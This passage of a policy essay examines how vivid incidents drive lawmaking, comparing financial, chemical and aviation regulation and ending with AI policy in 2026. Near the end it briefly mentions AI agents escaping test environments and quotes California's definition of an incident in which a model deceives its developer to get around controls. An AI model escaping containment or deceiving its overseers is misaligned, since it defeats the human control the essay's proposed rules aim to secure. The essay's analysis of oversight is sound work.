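This pattern fits the theory that vivid harms attract laws, but there is another explanation. Someone harmed by a company's product may be able to complain, sue or go to a regulator, but the victim of an anonymous deepfake has nobody to pursue, so a new law may be the only remedy. In one of the database's latest entries in September, a former police officer in California had pleaded guilty after using a licence-plate reading system to track a woman he was seeing. Existing law dealt with him, so the absence of a new AI law does not show neglect. In another entry, from Australia, software that writes up medical appointments added a false claim of illegal drug use to a patient's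 record. Errors like this are more likely to be neglected, because a patient may never see the record.

We can't tell from the database how common such errors are. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that the database relies on journalists and so contains too many attention-grabbing incidents. She suspects that it undercounts "integration harm", in which a system works as designed but causes harm because of where it is deployed. Some harms, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, hardly ever appear as separate incidents.

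Journalists also influence legislators, so the database and the laws may omit the same harms. The prevalence of deepfakes in both is therefore weak evidence that deepfakes deserve the attention. A fair comparison needs evidence gathered independently of the news, such as audits of a random sample of medical records, or surveys asking people whether they have lost or been denied a job or benefit because of an automated decision.

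### Ranking risks and logging stopped work

An organisation can guard against crowding out with two short documents.

An organization should rank its main risks before anything goes wrong. Each entry needs a rough estimate of annual harm (how often the failure happens multiplied by the damage it does each time) and the number of people working on the risk. After an incident, someone who isn't leading the response should revise the ranking. That person can change the estimates for risks the incident bears on, but should leave the others alone unless somebody can name new evidence. Comparing the new ranking with the old one will show if a risk has dropped simply because nobody mentioned it that month.

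The ranking should cover all the work, not only this year's changes. Morgenstern complained that the EPA argued over small increases and cuts while nobody examined the much larger underlying budgets, and that it rarely compared programmes with each other.

The second document is a log of work that stopped because of the response. For each item, it records who moved, what they were doing, how long they will be away and the likely effects of their absence. It also includes planned work that never started. A log like this would have shown what work staff left when OpenAI moved them to security, safety and alignment in August.

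Suppose risk A costs an organisation $20 million a year and risk B costs $40 million. The first team on either risk cuts its cost by 20%, and a second team cuts what is left by 10%, because the easy improvements come first. Morgenstern suspected that EPA spending had similar diminishing returns. The organisation has one team on each risk. Then a vivid failure of type A happens, and managers consider moving the team from B to A.

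| Teams on A | Teams on B | Cost removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | $5.6 million |
| 1 | 1 | $12 million |
| 0 | 2 | $11.2 million |
| 2 | 1 | $13.6 million |
| 1 | 2 | $15.2 million |

If both teams work on A, the first removes $4 million a year and the second removes another $1.6 million. If one team works on each, they remove $4 million and $8 million. Moving the second team to A would therefore remove $6.4 million less a year.

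The last two rows show what happens if the incident brings in money for a third team. Putting the new team on A adds $1.6 million and takes nothing from B, so there is no crowding out. The organisation is still spending badly, because putting the team on B would have added $3.2 million. Superfund may have been such a case.

The incident might also show that A is worse than anyone thought. Two teams on A remove 28% of its cost, while one team on each removes 20% of both costs, so putting both teams on A is better only if A's cost is more than 2.5 times B's, or above $100 million a year. That is more than five times the current estimate. In the earlier examples, one incident multiplied the estimated rate by 2.7 for a system with a short record, which would raise A's cost to $54 million, and by 7.3 for a system with almost no record, which would raise it to $146 million. Managers should move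 B's team only in a case like the second, and even then they should log a return date. If the move turned out to be unnecessary, it would cost $1.6 million over three months and $12.8 million over two years.

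## Deciding whether to make law while attention lasts

An organisation can reorder its own work at any time, but a legislature takes up only a few subjects a year and tends to choose the ones voters are worried about. After a crisis, legislators can pass a permanent law at once, pass a law with a sunset clause, or wait until investigators have found the cause. A quick law may fix the wrong thing, as Congress seems to have done when it set a minimum number of flying hours for pilots. If legislators wait, voters may have lost interest by the time the investigators report, and no law may pass.

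The best evidence comes from finance, where Congress passed two large laws, each within two years of a crisis, and researchers have studied both since. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 followed accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. It created a board to oversee auditors and required companies to report on their *internal controls*, procedures such as requiring two signatures on large payments. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 followed the financial crisis of 2008. It tightened supervision of large banks and limited their trading for their own profit.

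### The case for an end date and the case for haste

The Yale law professor Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, argues that legislators who want to be re-elected have to act before anyone knows what went wrong, so they adopt proposals that campaigners had already prepared, often for a different problem. Sarbanes-Oxley's audit of internal controls came from a 1991 law about banks, and Romano says nobody analysed whether it would suit public companies of every size. Dodd-Frank runs to 848 pages, against 37 for the main banking law of 1933, but it did not deal with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies that she places at the centre of the financial crisis.

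Once passed, a bad law is hard to repeal because both houses of Congress and the president normally have to agree. Romano would make every crisis law expire after five or six years unless Congress renewed it. Before the law expired, independent experts would review it against criteria in its text, and Congress would have to vote on their recommendation even if its committees ignored it. She also wants regulators to be able to grant exemptions so they can try different rules and compare the results.

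The Columbia law professor Coffee (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that the greater danger is too little law. Banks are well organised and track every detail of regulation, while the people a bank failure would hurt are scattered and have little reason to do the same. A crisis briefly reverses this advantage. Afterwards the industry gets the new rules delayed, loosely enforced and eventually cut back, a pattern Coffee calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Rules that make banks safer are especially hard to defend because they can also reduce lending, and hardly anybody wants less lending.

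The clearest example in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) is bankers' pay. The paper reports that Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still paid $5.33 billion in bonuses. Dodd-Frank told regulators to restrict bonuses that encouraged dangerous risks. They drafted rules in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither version. The 2016 draft would have made top executives at the largest banks wait four years for 60% of their bonuses. Another attempt in 2024 stalled when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did not join it.

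Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby on financial law all the time, so business does face opposition. She also argues that Coffee contradicts himself by saying that industry dominates the regulators while trusting the same regulators to correct a crisis law's mistakes. But both claims could be true if companies push against whatever costs them money. They would get rid of the mistakes first and then try to remove the sound rules too.

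Neither side can settle the matter by pointing to how a law began. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes scholars who treat the conditions in which a law passed as evidence against it, but a hasty law can still turn out well. Major rules can also pass without a crisis. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the American acid rain programme, which Congress created in 1990. Even the oldest example of crisis lawmaking in this literature is doubtful. Coffee says that Britain's Parliament restricted new companies in a rage after the South Sea Bubble burst in 1720, but the Bubble Act became law that June, months before the crash. Coffee himself notes that the South Sea Company supported it to keep out competitors.

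### What the Sarbanes-Oxley audits cost

Section 404(a) of Sarbanes-Oxley makes managers assess their company's internal controls every year, and section 404(b) makes an outside auditor check them. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that the managers' assessments would cost $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company, but admitted that it had little data.

Companies soon ridiculed that figure, as the finance executives' magazine *CFO* recalled. A survey of 217 companies put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million, compared with the $1.94 million they had expected in January 2004, according to Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates*. That is 48 times the official forecast, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The survey's total included $1.3 million in auditors' fees, which the forecast left out, and the companies had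 average revenues of $5 billion, so the cost was less than a tenth of 1% of their revenue.

A fairer comparison uses smaller companies that had to do only the managers' part. In a survey by SEC staff (2009), these companies reported an average cost of $425,000 before reforms in 2007 and $336,000 afterwards. The companies that answered therefore spent, on average, about four times the forecast. The median cost before the reforms was $111,000, much closer to the forecast, so a few expensive cases explain much of the gap.

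The reforms addressed part of the problem. The new audit board's 2004 standard had required a full audit of internal controls, but in 2007 the board let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks. Among companies that had to have the audit, the average cost of complying with both parts fell 19%, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million.

Compliance remained expensive for small companies. Those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares that had the audit anyway spent $690,000 on average, or at least 0.9% of the value of those shares every year. The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above the $75 million threshold, which had to comply, with similar companies just below it, which did not yet have to. He found that compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below the threshold, and in 2012 it exempted most newly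 listed companies.

### What the audits bought

In the SEC's survey, 73% of executives said section 404 had improved their company's controls, and 48% said it had helped prevent or detect fraud. Most of those who answered an optional question thought the costs exceeded the benefits. But executives see the costs directly, while much of the benefit goes to investors. SEC staff also interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other users of financial statements, who were generally positive about the section.

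GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) looked for harm from the exemptions by examining 100 companies that had corrected their published accounts. It found ineffective controls at 41 of the 56 exempt companies (73%) and 26 of the 44 others (59%), a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. It also found that a company's audit fees typically rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year it lost its exemption.

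In *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, Coates (2025) made the defenders' case to Congress, citing research in which companies that fixed weak controls, with an auditor's confirmation, saw changes of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in the return that shareholders demanded. For a company with $500 million in shares, a reduction of half a point would be worth $2.5 million a year, slightly more than the average cost of complying. But only companies that had a weakness and fixed it would benefit this way, and they may have been improving in other ways too.

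Coates also argued that the law can't have stifled stock market listings, because 2021 was a record year for them. That is weak evidence about the audits, because most newly listed companies had been exempt from them since 2012. His earlier review with Suraj Srinivasan, which covered 120 papers, was more cautious. According to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), they found that many predicted harms had not appeared, but that it was hard to show the law had been beneficial overall.

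The audit requirement was therefore probably an overcorrection for small companies, but nobody has shown that it was one for large companies. Regulators took five years to lower the cost and Congress took eight to exempt the smallest companies, which is slower than the quick correction Coffee describes. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to go further and exempt every company with less than $2 billion of publicly held shares, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). The SEC estimates that 26.7% of companies would be newly exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. The evidence of excessive cost comes from companies far below the $2 billion limit. When the SEC's own staff studied medium-sized companies in 2011, they found no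 specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of protection, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011).

### Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank put every bank with more than $50 billion in assets under the strictest supervision. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, though it let the Federal Reserve apply tougher standards to banks above $100 billion. Coffee thought $50 billion had been too low, but warned that year that $250 billion might be too high. He pointed to Countrywide, a mortgage lender that had led the fall in lending standards before 2008 and whose assets were between the two thresholds. He expected the Federal Reserve to use its remaining power sparingly, and in 2019 it eased its requirements for banks in that range.

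Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled its assets to more than $200 billion between 2019 and 2021. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

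The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and gave four causes for the bank's failure. The bank's managers had failed to manage its risks. Supervisors had not understood how vulnerable it was, and had not acted firmly enough on the weaknesses they did find. Looser rules after the 2018 law and a less assertive style of supervision had made their work harder. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks.

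The review said that the old rules "may not have prevented" the bank's failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Under the old liquidity rule, which required banks to hold enough assets that they could sell quickly, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, giving supervisors an early sign of trouble. The old stress tests might not have helped, because the Federal Reserve's scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would stay low, and the bank failed because they rose.

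Michael Barr, who led the review, was judging decisions made under his predecessor, so a second opinion is useful. The law firm Davis Polk reads the Federal Reserve's inspector general as placing more blame on the supervisors. On that reading, the loosened rules reduced scrutiny only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Davis Polk works for large banks, but its reading is compatible with the review's main findings. Supervisors had issued many warnings and could have enforced them without a new law. The 2018 loosening probably made the failure somewhat more likely, but it was not the main cause.

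The aftermath fits Coffee's pattern better than Romano's. In July 2023 regulators proposed that banks with more than $100 billion in assets should count unrealised losses on many of their bonds. Such losses were the weakness at Silicon Valley Bank. Regulators put the proposal into a much larger package, based on a 2017 international agreement, that would have raised large banks' requirements for capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) by about 16%. Banks campaigned against the package, and regulators never finished it. Three years after Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the fix for unrealised losses was still not in force. From April 2026, regulators eased a limit on borrowing at the largest banks, cutting the capital it required of their main subsidiaries by more than a quarter.

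Romano could fairly say that regulators attached a ready-made package to a crisis with a narrower cause. A separate rule on bond losses would have had fewer opponents and might well have passed.

### How calm weakens rules

Rules can weaken even without lobbying. In *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under- and Over-Regulation*, the economist Joshua Aizenman (2009) modelled people who learn from experience how likely a crisis is. A long calm lowers their estimate, so they support weaker regulation until a crisis raises their estimate and they demand strict rules.

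A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose people think the yearly chance of a banking crisis is either 1% or 5%, and at first they give the two figures equal weight, so their estimate is 3%. A calm year is slightly more likely if the true figure is 1%, so their estimate falls to 2.6% after 10 calm years and to about 2.1% after 25. If a crisis then strikes, the estimate jumps to 3.6%, because a crisis is five times as likely if the true figure is 5%.

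Suppose that a crisis would cost $1 trillion, and that strict rules would halve the chance of one at a cost of $13 billion a year. The rules are worthwhile as long as the estimated annual chance of a crisis without them is above 2.6%. Even without panic or lobbying, people would support the rules at first, drop them after about ten calm years had lowered their estimate below that level, and bring them back after a crisis.

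Their one mistake was to overlook that the rules prevented half of the crises during those ten years, so the calm was weaker evidence about the underlying danger than people assumed. If they had allowed for this, they would have kept the rules for about 20 years instead of ten. A legislator who hears that a rule is unnecessary because nothing has gone wrong should ask how much of the calm the rule produced.

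The historical record fits the model. *Regulatory Cycles*, a 2018 International Monetary Fund working paper by Jihad Dagher, studied ten of the most infamous financial booms and crashes since the eighteenth century. Dagher found that governments repeatedly added to the booms by loosening rules, subsidising credit and supervising lightly. They tightened rules after the crash, but the new rules did not always survive the next boom. Because Dagher chose famous crashes, his cases can't show how often governments loosened rules and no crash followed. They also don't establish whether the loosening came from learning, as in Aizenman's model, or from lobbying.

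### Whether sunset clauses lead to real review

Romano bases her hopes on the experience of American states. In the late 1970s, 35 of them passed laws under which government agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. The reviews closed some minor agencies but no major ones, and they seem to have improved how others worked. By 1990 enthusiasm had faded because the reviews took so much time and money, though more than 20 states still carried out some form of them. Romano concedes the research is limited and mostly descriptive. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee a careful review, since Congress routinely extends expiring federal tax breaks with little scrutiny.

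Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, a surveillance law, six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Sixteen of its powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but after two short extensions Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two came up for renewal again in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. This time Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline forced a vote, but the review was serious largely because new information had come out.

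Good rules can also lapse for reasons unrelated to their merits. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about hacking expired on 30 September 2025, as the US government shut down over a budget dispute, and Congress did not revive it until November. In Texas in 2017, the lieutenant governor held back a bill that would have kept several agencies open, including the one that licenses doctors, to force a special session on unrelated laws. Anyone who wants something else from the legislature can use an expiry date in this way.

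A sunset clause should also start counting when the rules take effect, not when the law passes. If Dodd-Frank had expired five years after it passed, Congress would have had to judge it in July 2015, when its main restriction on banks' trading was only just taking full effect and the rules on pay did not exist.

### What an end date is worth

Suppose a law drafted in a crisis has a 60% chance of being good. A good law is worth $3 billion a year, and a bad one does $2 billion of net harm a year. Waiting two years for an investigation raises the chance of a good law to 90%, but Congress may have lost interest by then. The table gives the average value of acting now and of waiting over 20 years.

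| Choice | Value over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Permanent law now | $20 billion |
| Law that expires after five years, and Congress always judges it correctly | $32 billion |
| Same law, and Congress always renews it | $20 billion |
| Same law, and Congress always lets it lapse | $5 billion |
| Wait two years, and Congress certainly acts | $45 billion |
| Wait two years, and there is a 25% chance that Congress acts | $11 billion |

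Waiting is better than passing a permanent law now only if the chance that Congress will act later is above 44%. Coffee believes the chance is usually much lower. If he is right, legislators should act during the crisis.

The value of the sunset clause depends on how well Congress reviews the law. If Congress always removes bad laws, the clause is worth having as long as good laws survive at least 56% of the time. If it removes only half of the bad ones, good laws have to survive at least 78% of the time. The calculation therefore needs estimates of how often bad laws stay, which worries Romano, and how often good laws lapse, which worries Coffee. These figures assume that Congress never amends a permanent law. It often does, so the real gap between a permanent law and a temporary one is probably smaller.

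When neglect is the main danger, legislators could require the review but let the law continue if nobody acts. A good law then can't lapse because of a budget dispute, though a bad law is also harder to remove.

### The American response in 2026

The breach at Hugging Face in July and the incidents that followed gave American politicians a similar choice. Their main national response so far is voluntary. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

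The companies will therefore hire auditors before the minimum standards are due. Sarbanes-Oxley is a warning, because much of its unexpected cost came from the detailed audit standard issued after the law passed. AI companies can easily afford an expensive audit, so the greater risk is a weak standard that lets every company pass. Coates argues that Congress had to create an audit board because the accounting profession had failed to oversee itself, and he considers the board's inspections a clear success. A similar body for AI would inspect the auditors' work and publish its findings.

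A voluntary accord is easy to revise, which suits a technology that changes every few months. But it depends on companies staying interested after the public has moved on. If the accord leads Congress to believe the problem is under control, Congress could miss its chance to pass a law.

Several states already had AI laws. After vetoing a broader bill in 2024, Governor Newsom of California asked a group of experts for advice. He signed a narrower law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, six months before the breach. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. California's law shows that legislators don't always need a disaster to act. It also provides for review without an expiry date, by requiring a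 state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027.

### Using incidents to win support

Some AI safety campaigners advise one another to expect more incidents and to publicise those that best support the policies they already favour, especially incidents that would alarm sceptics who care about national security. Kuran and Sunstein would call these campaigners availability entrepreneurs. Their argument is close to Coffee's. They point to a bill that would make companies screen synthetic DNA orders for dangerous viruses. The industry supports it, but it has waited in committee for months because no terrorist attack has yet made the danger vivid.

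The objection is that campaigners who start with a policy and then look for an incident will produce the mismatches Romano describes. The AI Kill Switch Act is an example, since its sponsors had drafted it before the breach they cited became public. Publicising only incidents that support their policy also gives the public a false idea of which failures are common. People who later discover this selection may discount accurate warnings too.

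Using an incident to get attention for a prepared policy is reasonable if the policy passes the prevention test or the shared-cause test. Campaigners could also write down in advance which kinds of incident would count against their policy, since someone who can't name any isn't learning from incidents.

### Choosing the kind of law

A prepared framework law gives an agency powers and leaves the details for later. A narrow rule fixes one known cause. A temporary rule limits a danger while people learn more about it.

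| Kind of law | When it works best | Main danger | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared framework | People already know which powers are missing | The agency never writes the detailed rules | A default rule that applies if the agency misses its deadline |
| Narrow rule | Investigators know the cause and the fix is cheap | It protects only against a repeat | Passing it separately from larger packages |
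| Temporary rule | The danger is serious and its cause unclear | A good rule lapses, or a bad one is renewed without thought | A review before the expiry date, with the criteria written in advance |

Dodd-Frank, which was largely a framework, shows the danger in the first row. It called for about 400 sets of rules, and regulators had missed 104 deadlines within a year, according to Romano. Congress had found a partial answer to missed deadlines in 1984, when it told the EPA to set standards for treating hazardous waste before burial. If the EPA missed its deadlines, burying untreated waste would automatically be banned. This gave industry a reason to want the standards finished, and the EPA largely met the deadlines.

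Congress could use all three kinds of law for AI. A framework could give an independent agency the power to investigate incidents, demand companies' records and order short pauses with published reasons. If the agency missed its deadline for writing reporting rules, California's rules could apply nationally until it finished. A narrow rule could require companies to have an outsider check that a test environment can't reach the internet before they run a model in it with reduced safeguards. A temporary rule could limit the number of such tests for a year after the checks begin, and the agency could use the year to find out how often agents still escape the test environments.

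## Keeping protection in place when nothing is happening

The safeguards people adopt after an incident have to last through the quiet years that follow. People tend to let safeguards lapse gradually, by no longer renewing, checking or enforcing them, and seldom decide to give them up. Two studies, one of homeowners and one of drug companies, measured how long caution lasts.

### How fast caution fades

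American homeowners have to renew flood insurance every year, and the federal government does not raise a town's rates after a flood, so the number of policies is a fair measure of how worried people are about flooding. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked the number of policies through 11,025 county-level floods over 18 years. Compared with the year before the flood, flooded towns had 8% more policies per person in the year of the flood and 9% more a year later. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years it was too small to detect.

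Buying more insurance after a flood could be sensible, but the later drop is harder to defend. Suppose two towns have each flooded eight times in 50 years, and one of them floods again. By the gamma-Poisson formula, that town's estimated flood rate is now 9/8 of the other's, or 12.5% higher. The gap stays at 12.5% however many dry years follow, because the formula divides both flood counts by the same number of years. If homeowners remembered the whole record, the gap in insurance should last too. Gallagher tested this idea against 50 years of flood records and found that the rise and fall made sense only if people gave recent floods more weight than old ones.

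People may forget the flood, or they may move away and be replaced by newcomers who never knew about it. The extra insurance policies disappeared faster in growing towns than in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers contribute to the decline, but Gallagher found no clear difference between counties with high and low migration.

Part of the rise comes from a rule about disaster aid, not from worry. Many people who receive federal disaster aid must buy flood insurance, and the economist Carolyn Kousky found in 2017 that this requirement explained much of the rise after hurricanes. The requirement can't explain why purchases also rose in towns that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded town. The rise there was a third as large and lasted six years, whether or not the two towns had similar flood histories.

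Some people who dropped their insurance may have been right to, since most homeowners pay 30% to 40% more than their expected damage. But most economists who study the question think too few people are insured. Gallagher suggests contracts that last several years or renew automatically, so a homeowner who does nothing stays insured.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, describe a similar cycle inside companies. They developed their theory from NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and tested it on 146 drug companies. Of these, 48 made a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as one that forced them to withdraw a drug for safety reasons or add the strongest kind of warning to its label. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big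 Mistakes* (2016), these companies then applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles about new trials, but became less cautious over time. The university attributes this to staff turnover, reorganisations, new executives, pressure from investors and complacency after a long spell without errors.

The study's evidence that caution fades is stronger than its evidence that this fading causes the next error. Regulators often order more trials after a safety problem, so some of the extra testing may have been compulsory and ended when the trials did. Drugs also take a decade or more to develop, so a withdrawal in 2003 may have had little to do with a company's priorities in 2000.

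### The chemical rules after West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded during a fire at a depot in West, Texas. GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014) put the amount at about 30 tons. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and hospitals treated more than 260 people, according to the *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2019) from the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents. The disaster followed years of neglect. ISHN's *EPA’s failure in West, Texas explosion is outrageous, says senator* reports that workplace safety inspectors had last visited the depot in 1985, and that the CSB had urged the EPA in 2002 to add ammonium nitrate to its list of chemicals needing oversight.

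That list is part of the EPA's Risk Management Program, which since the 1990s has required sites that hold large amounts of the listed chemicals to analyse their worst possible accident, work to prevent it and plan for emergencies. The West depot came under the program only because it also stored ammonia.

The EPA has changed the program's rules repeatedly since the explosion:

- January 2017: the EPA tightened the rules, following an order that President Obama had issued in August 2013. Companies would have to investigate the root causes of accidents, hire outside auditors, study safer technologies and tell the public more.
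- December 2019: under President Trump, the EPA rescinded most of the new prevention requirements. Most of the 2017 rule had never taken effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026).
- March 2024: under President Biden, the EPA restored many of the requirements and added others. The riskiest refineries and chemical plants would have to adopt at least one safer technology or practice, and workers could stop a job that might cause a catastrophic release.
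- March 2025: after Trump's return, the EPA announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule.
- February 2026: the EPA proposed to remove or weaken much of it. The change was still only a proposal in August, when the law firm Spencer Fane described it in Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), and in late September, when the campaign group Earthjustice updated Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*.

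The rules changed direction when the presidency changed hands. Fading memory doesn't explain these dates well, because the 2024 tightening came 11 years after the explosion, and the 2019 loosening came just after a new disaster. On 27 November 2019 an explosion at a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, forced about 50,000 people to leave their homes, and the EPA published the looser rule three weeks later. EPA officials later said that the 2024 rule might have prevented that explosion or reduced the damage, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *A New EPA Rule Is Meant to Prevent Chemical Disasters* (2024).

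The EPA has never added ammonium nitrate to the list. The CSB recommended adding it in January 2016, but the EPA left it out of the 2017 rule and said it planned no immediate action. In March 2019 the CSB closed the recommendation and classed the EPA's response as unacceptable. In its *Response to Comments* on the 2024 rule, the EPA promised only to consider the matter, and ammonium nitrate isn't among the 14 issues in the 2026 proposal. About 1,300 American sites store the fertiliser.

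The fertiliser industry argues that it already follows voluntary safety programmes and that any change would be better made in other agencies' rules. In 2024 the EPA also pointed to other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, whose chemical security programme had lapsed in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it. The rules that followed West have changed direction three times, and a fourth change is pending, but they still do not cover the chemical that exploded there.

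### What the rollback would save

The EPA now wants to remove regulatory burdens where no specific data show that the rules reduce accidents. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, notes that the agency also cites a fall in reportable accidents. This is a fair point against the 2024 rule, because the fall happened before most of the rule applied. But companies had until May 2027 to comply with most of the requirements, so there could be no data yet on their effects. A fall in ordinary accidents is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

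EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) estimates that the rollback would save about $237 million a year. Preventing enough damage to match that cost would be hard. In 2024 the EPA estimated that ordinary accidents at these sites cost $540 million a year, so the requirements would pay for themselves if they prevented about 44% of that damage. They would also pay for themselves if, about every nine years, they prevented one disaster on the scale of the 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23 workers and cost about $2 billion.

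However, about 70% of the saving comes from dropping the requirement to adopt safer technology. Outside audits cost at most $7.5 million a year and would pay for themselves if they prevented 1.4% of ordinary accident damage. Backup power for the monitors at the edges of sites costs $0.3 million a year nationwide. The EPA has a serious argument for dropping or narrowing the expensive requirement, but a weak one for dropping the cheap ones. It should also have to estimate how many accidents its changes will cause, just as it should have had to estimate how many the 2024 rule would prevent. In 2024 it calculated only how many accidents the rule would need to prevent to break even.

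### Why the right-to-know law lasted

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In August 1985 a leak from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to hospital. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It requires companies to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they store, and to report every year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The EPA publishes the release figures.

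The law has now lasted 40 years, partly because Congress wrote its main duties into the statute. The EPA can't repeal a statute when a new president takes office, but it can rewrite its own rules, including those of the Risk Management Program. The basic program, which Congress ordered in 1990 with Bhopal in mind, has survived too, and the EPA has removed only requirements that it added later.

The law also produces release figures that people use every year. When the EPA published the first ones in 1989, journalists ranked the worst polluters, and the economist James Hamilton found that the publicly traded companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. States, researchers and residents came to depend on the figures. In 2006 the EPA let more companies file a shorter form with less detail. Twelve states sued, and in 2009 Congress restored the old requirement.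 Few people outside the industry would notice if a chemical plant stopped hiring an outside auditor, so audits have fewer defenders.

A protective law can stay in force without working well. A 1986 US law requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals they store, and in 2012 the fertilizer depot in West, Texas, reported that it could hold 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. But the firefighters who went to a fire there in 2013 did not understand that the chemical could explode. Reported toxic releases fell by nearly half in the law's first decade or so, but companies estimate their own figures and other laws were also cutting pollution, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to this law.

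### Learning from accidents that almost happened

Regular reports of near misses can give people new evidence about accident risks in years when nobody dies, as the release figures do for pollution. American aviation learned the value of such reports after 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

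The FAA set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the scheme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It removes identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days usually escapes a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA receives about 100,000 reports in a typical year.

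OpenAI repeated United's mistake within a single company. What one team had seen in May did not reach the people who restarted the tests in July. They could have learned of it through a channel for sharing such reports between teams.

Collecting reports isn't enough, because people also have to recognise near misses as warnings. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines improved after a near miss only if it belonged to a recognised category that had already caused accidents. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) gives fires and ice on the wings as examples of near misses that airlines heed, and an aircraft rolling on the runway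 when it should be stationary as one that gets less attention.

A risky habit can also look safe because it has worked before. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet landed too steeply and too fast at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had made similar approaches to the short runway before without trouble.

Close-call counts also depend on exposure. Over one month, monitoring at four airports found aircraft within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in Atlanta and five times in Memphis. But Memphis had far fewer aircraft interactions, so its rate was about 30 per 100,000 interactions, compared with 8 in Atlanta. Five events are too few for much confidence in the Memphis rate, and it is still unclear, as Madsen and his colleagues asked, whether frequent close calls meant greater danger or more skilful controllers. Investigators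 could find out by checking whether anyone had planned for the aircraft to be that close.

### What AI developers must report

AI developers have no counterpart to the NASA scheme, and the legal duties start too late to provide one. California's law applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
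- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

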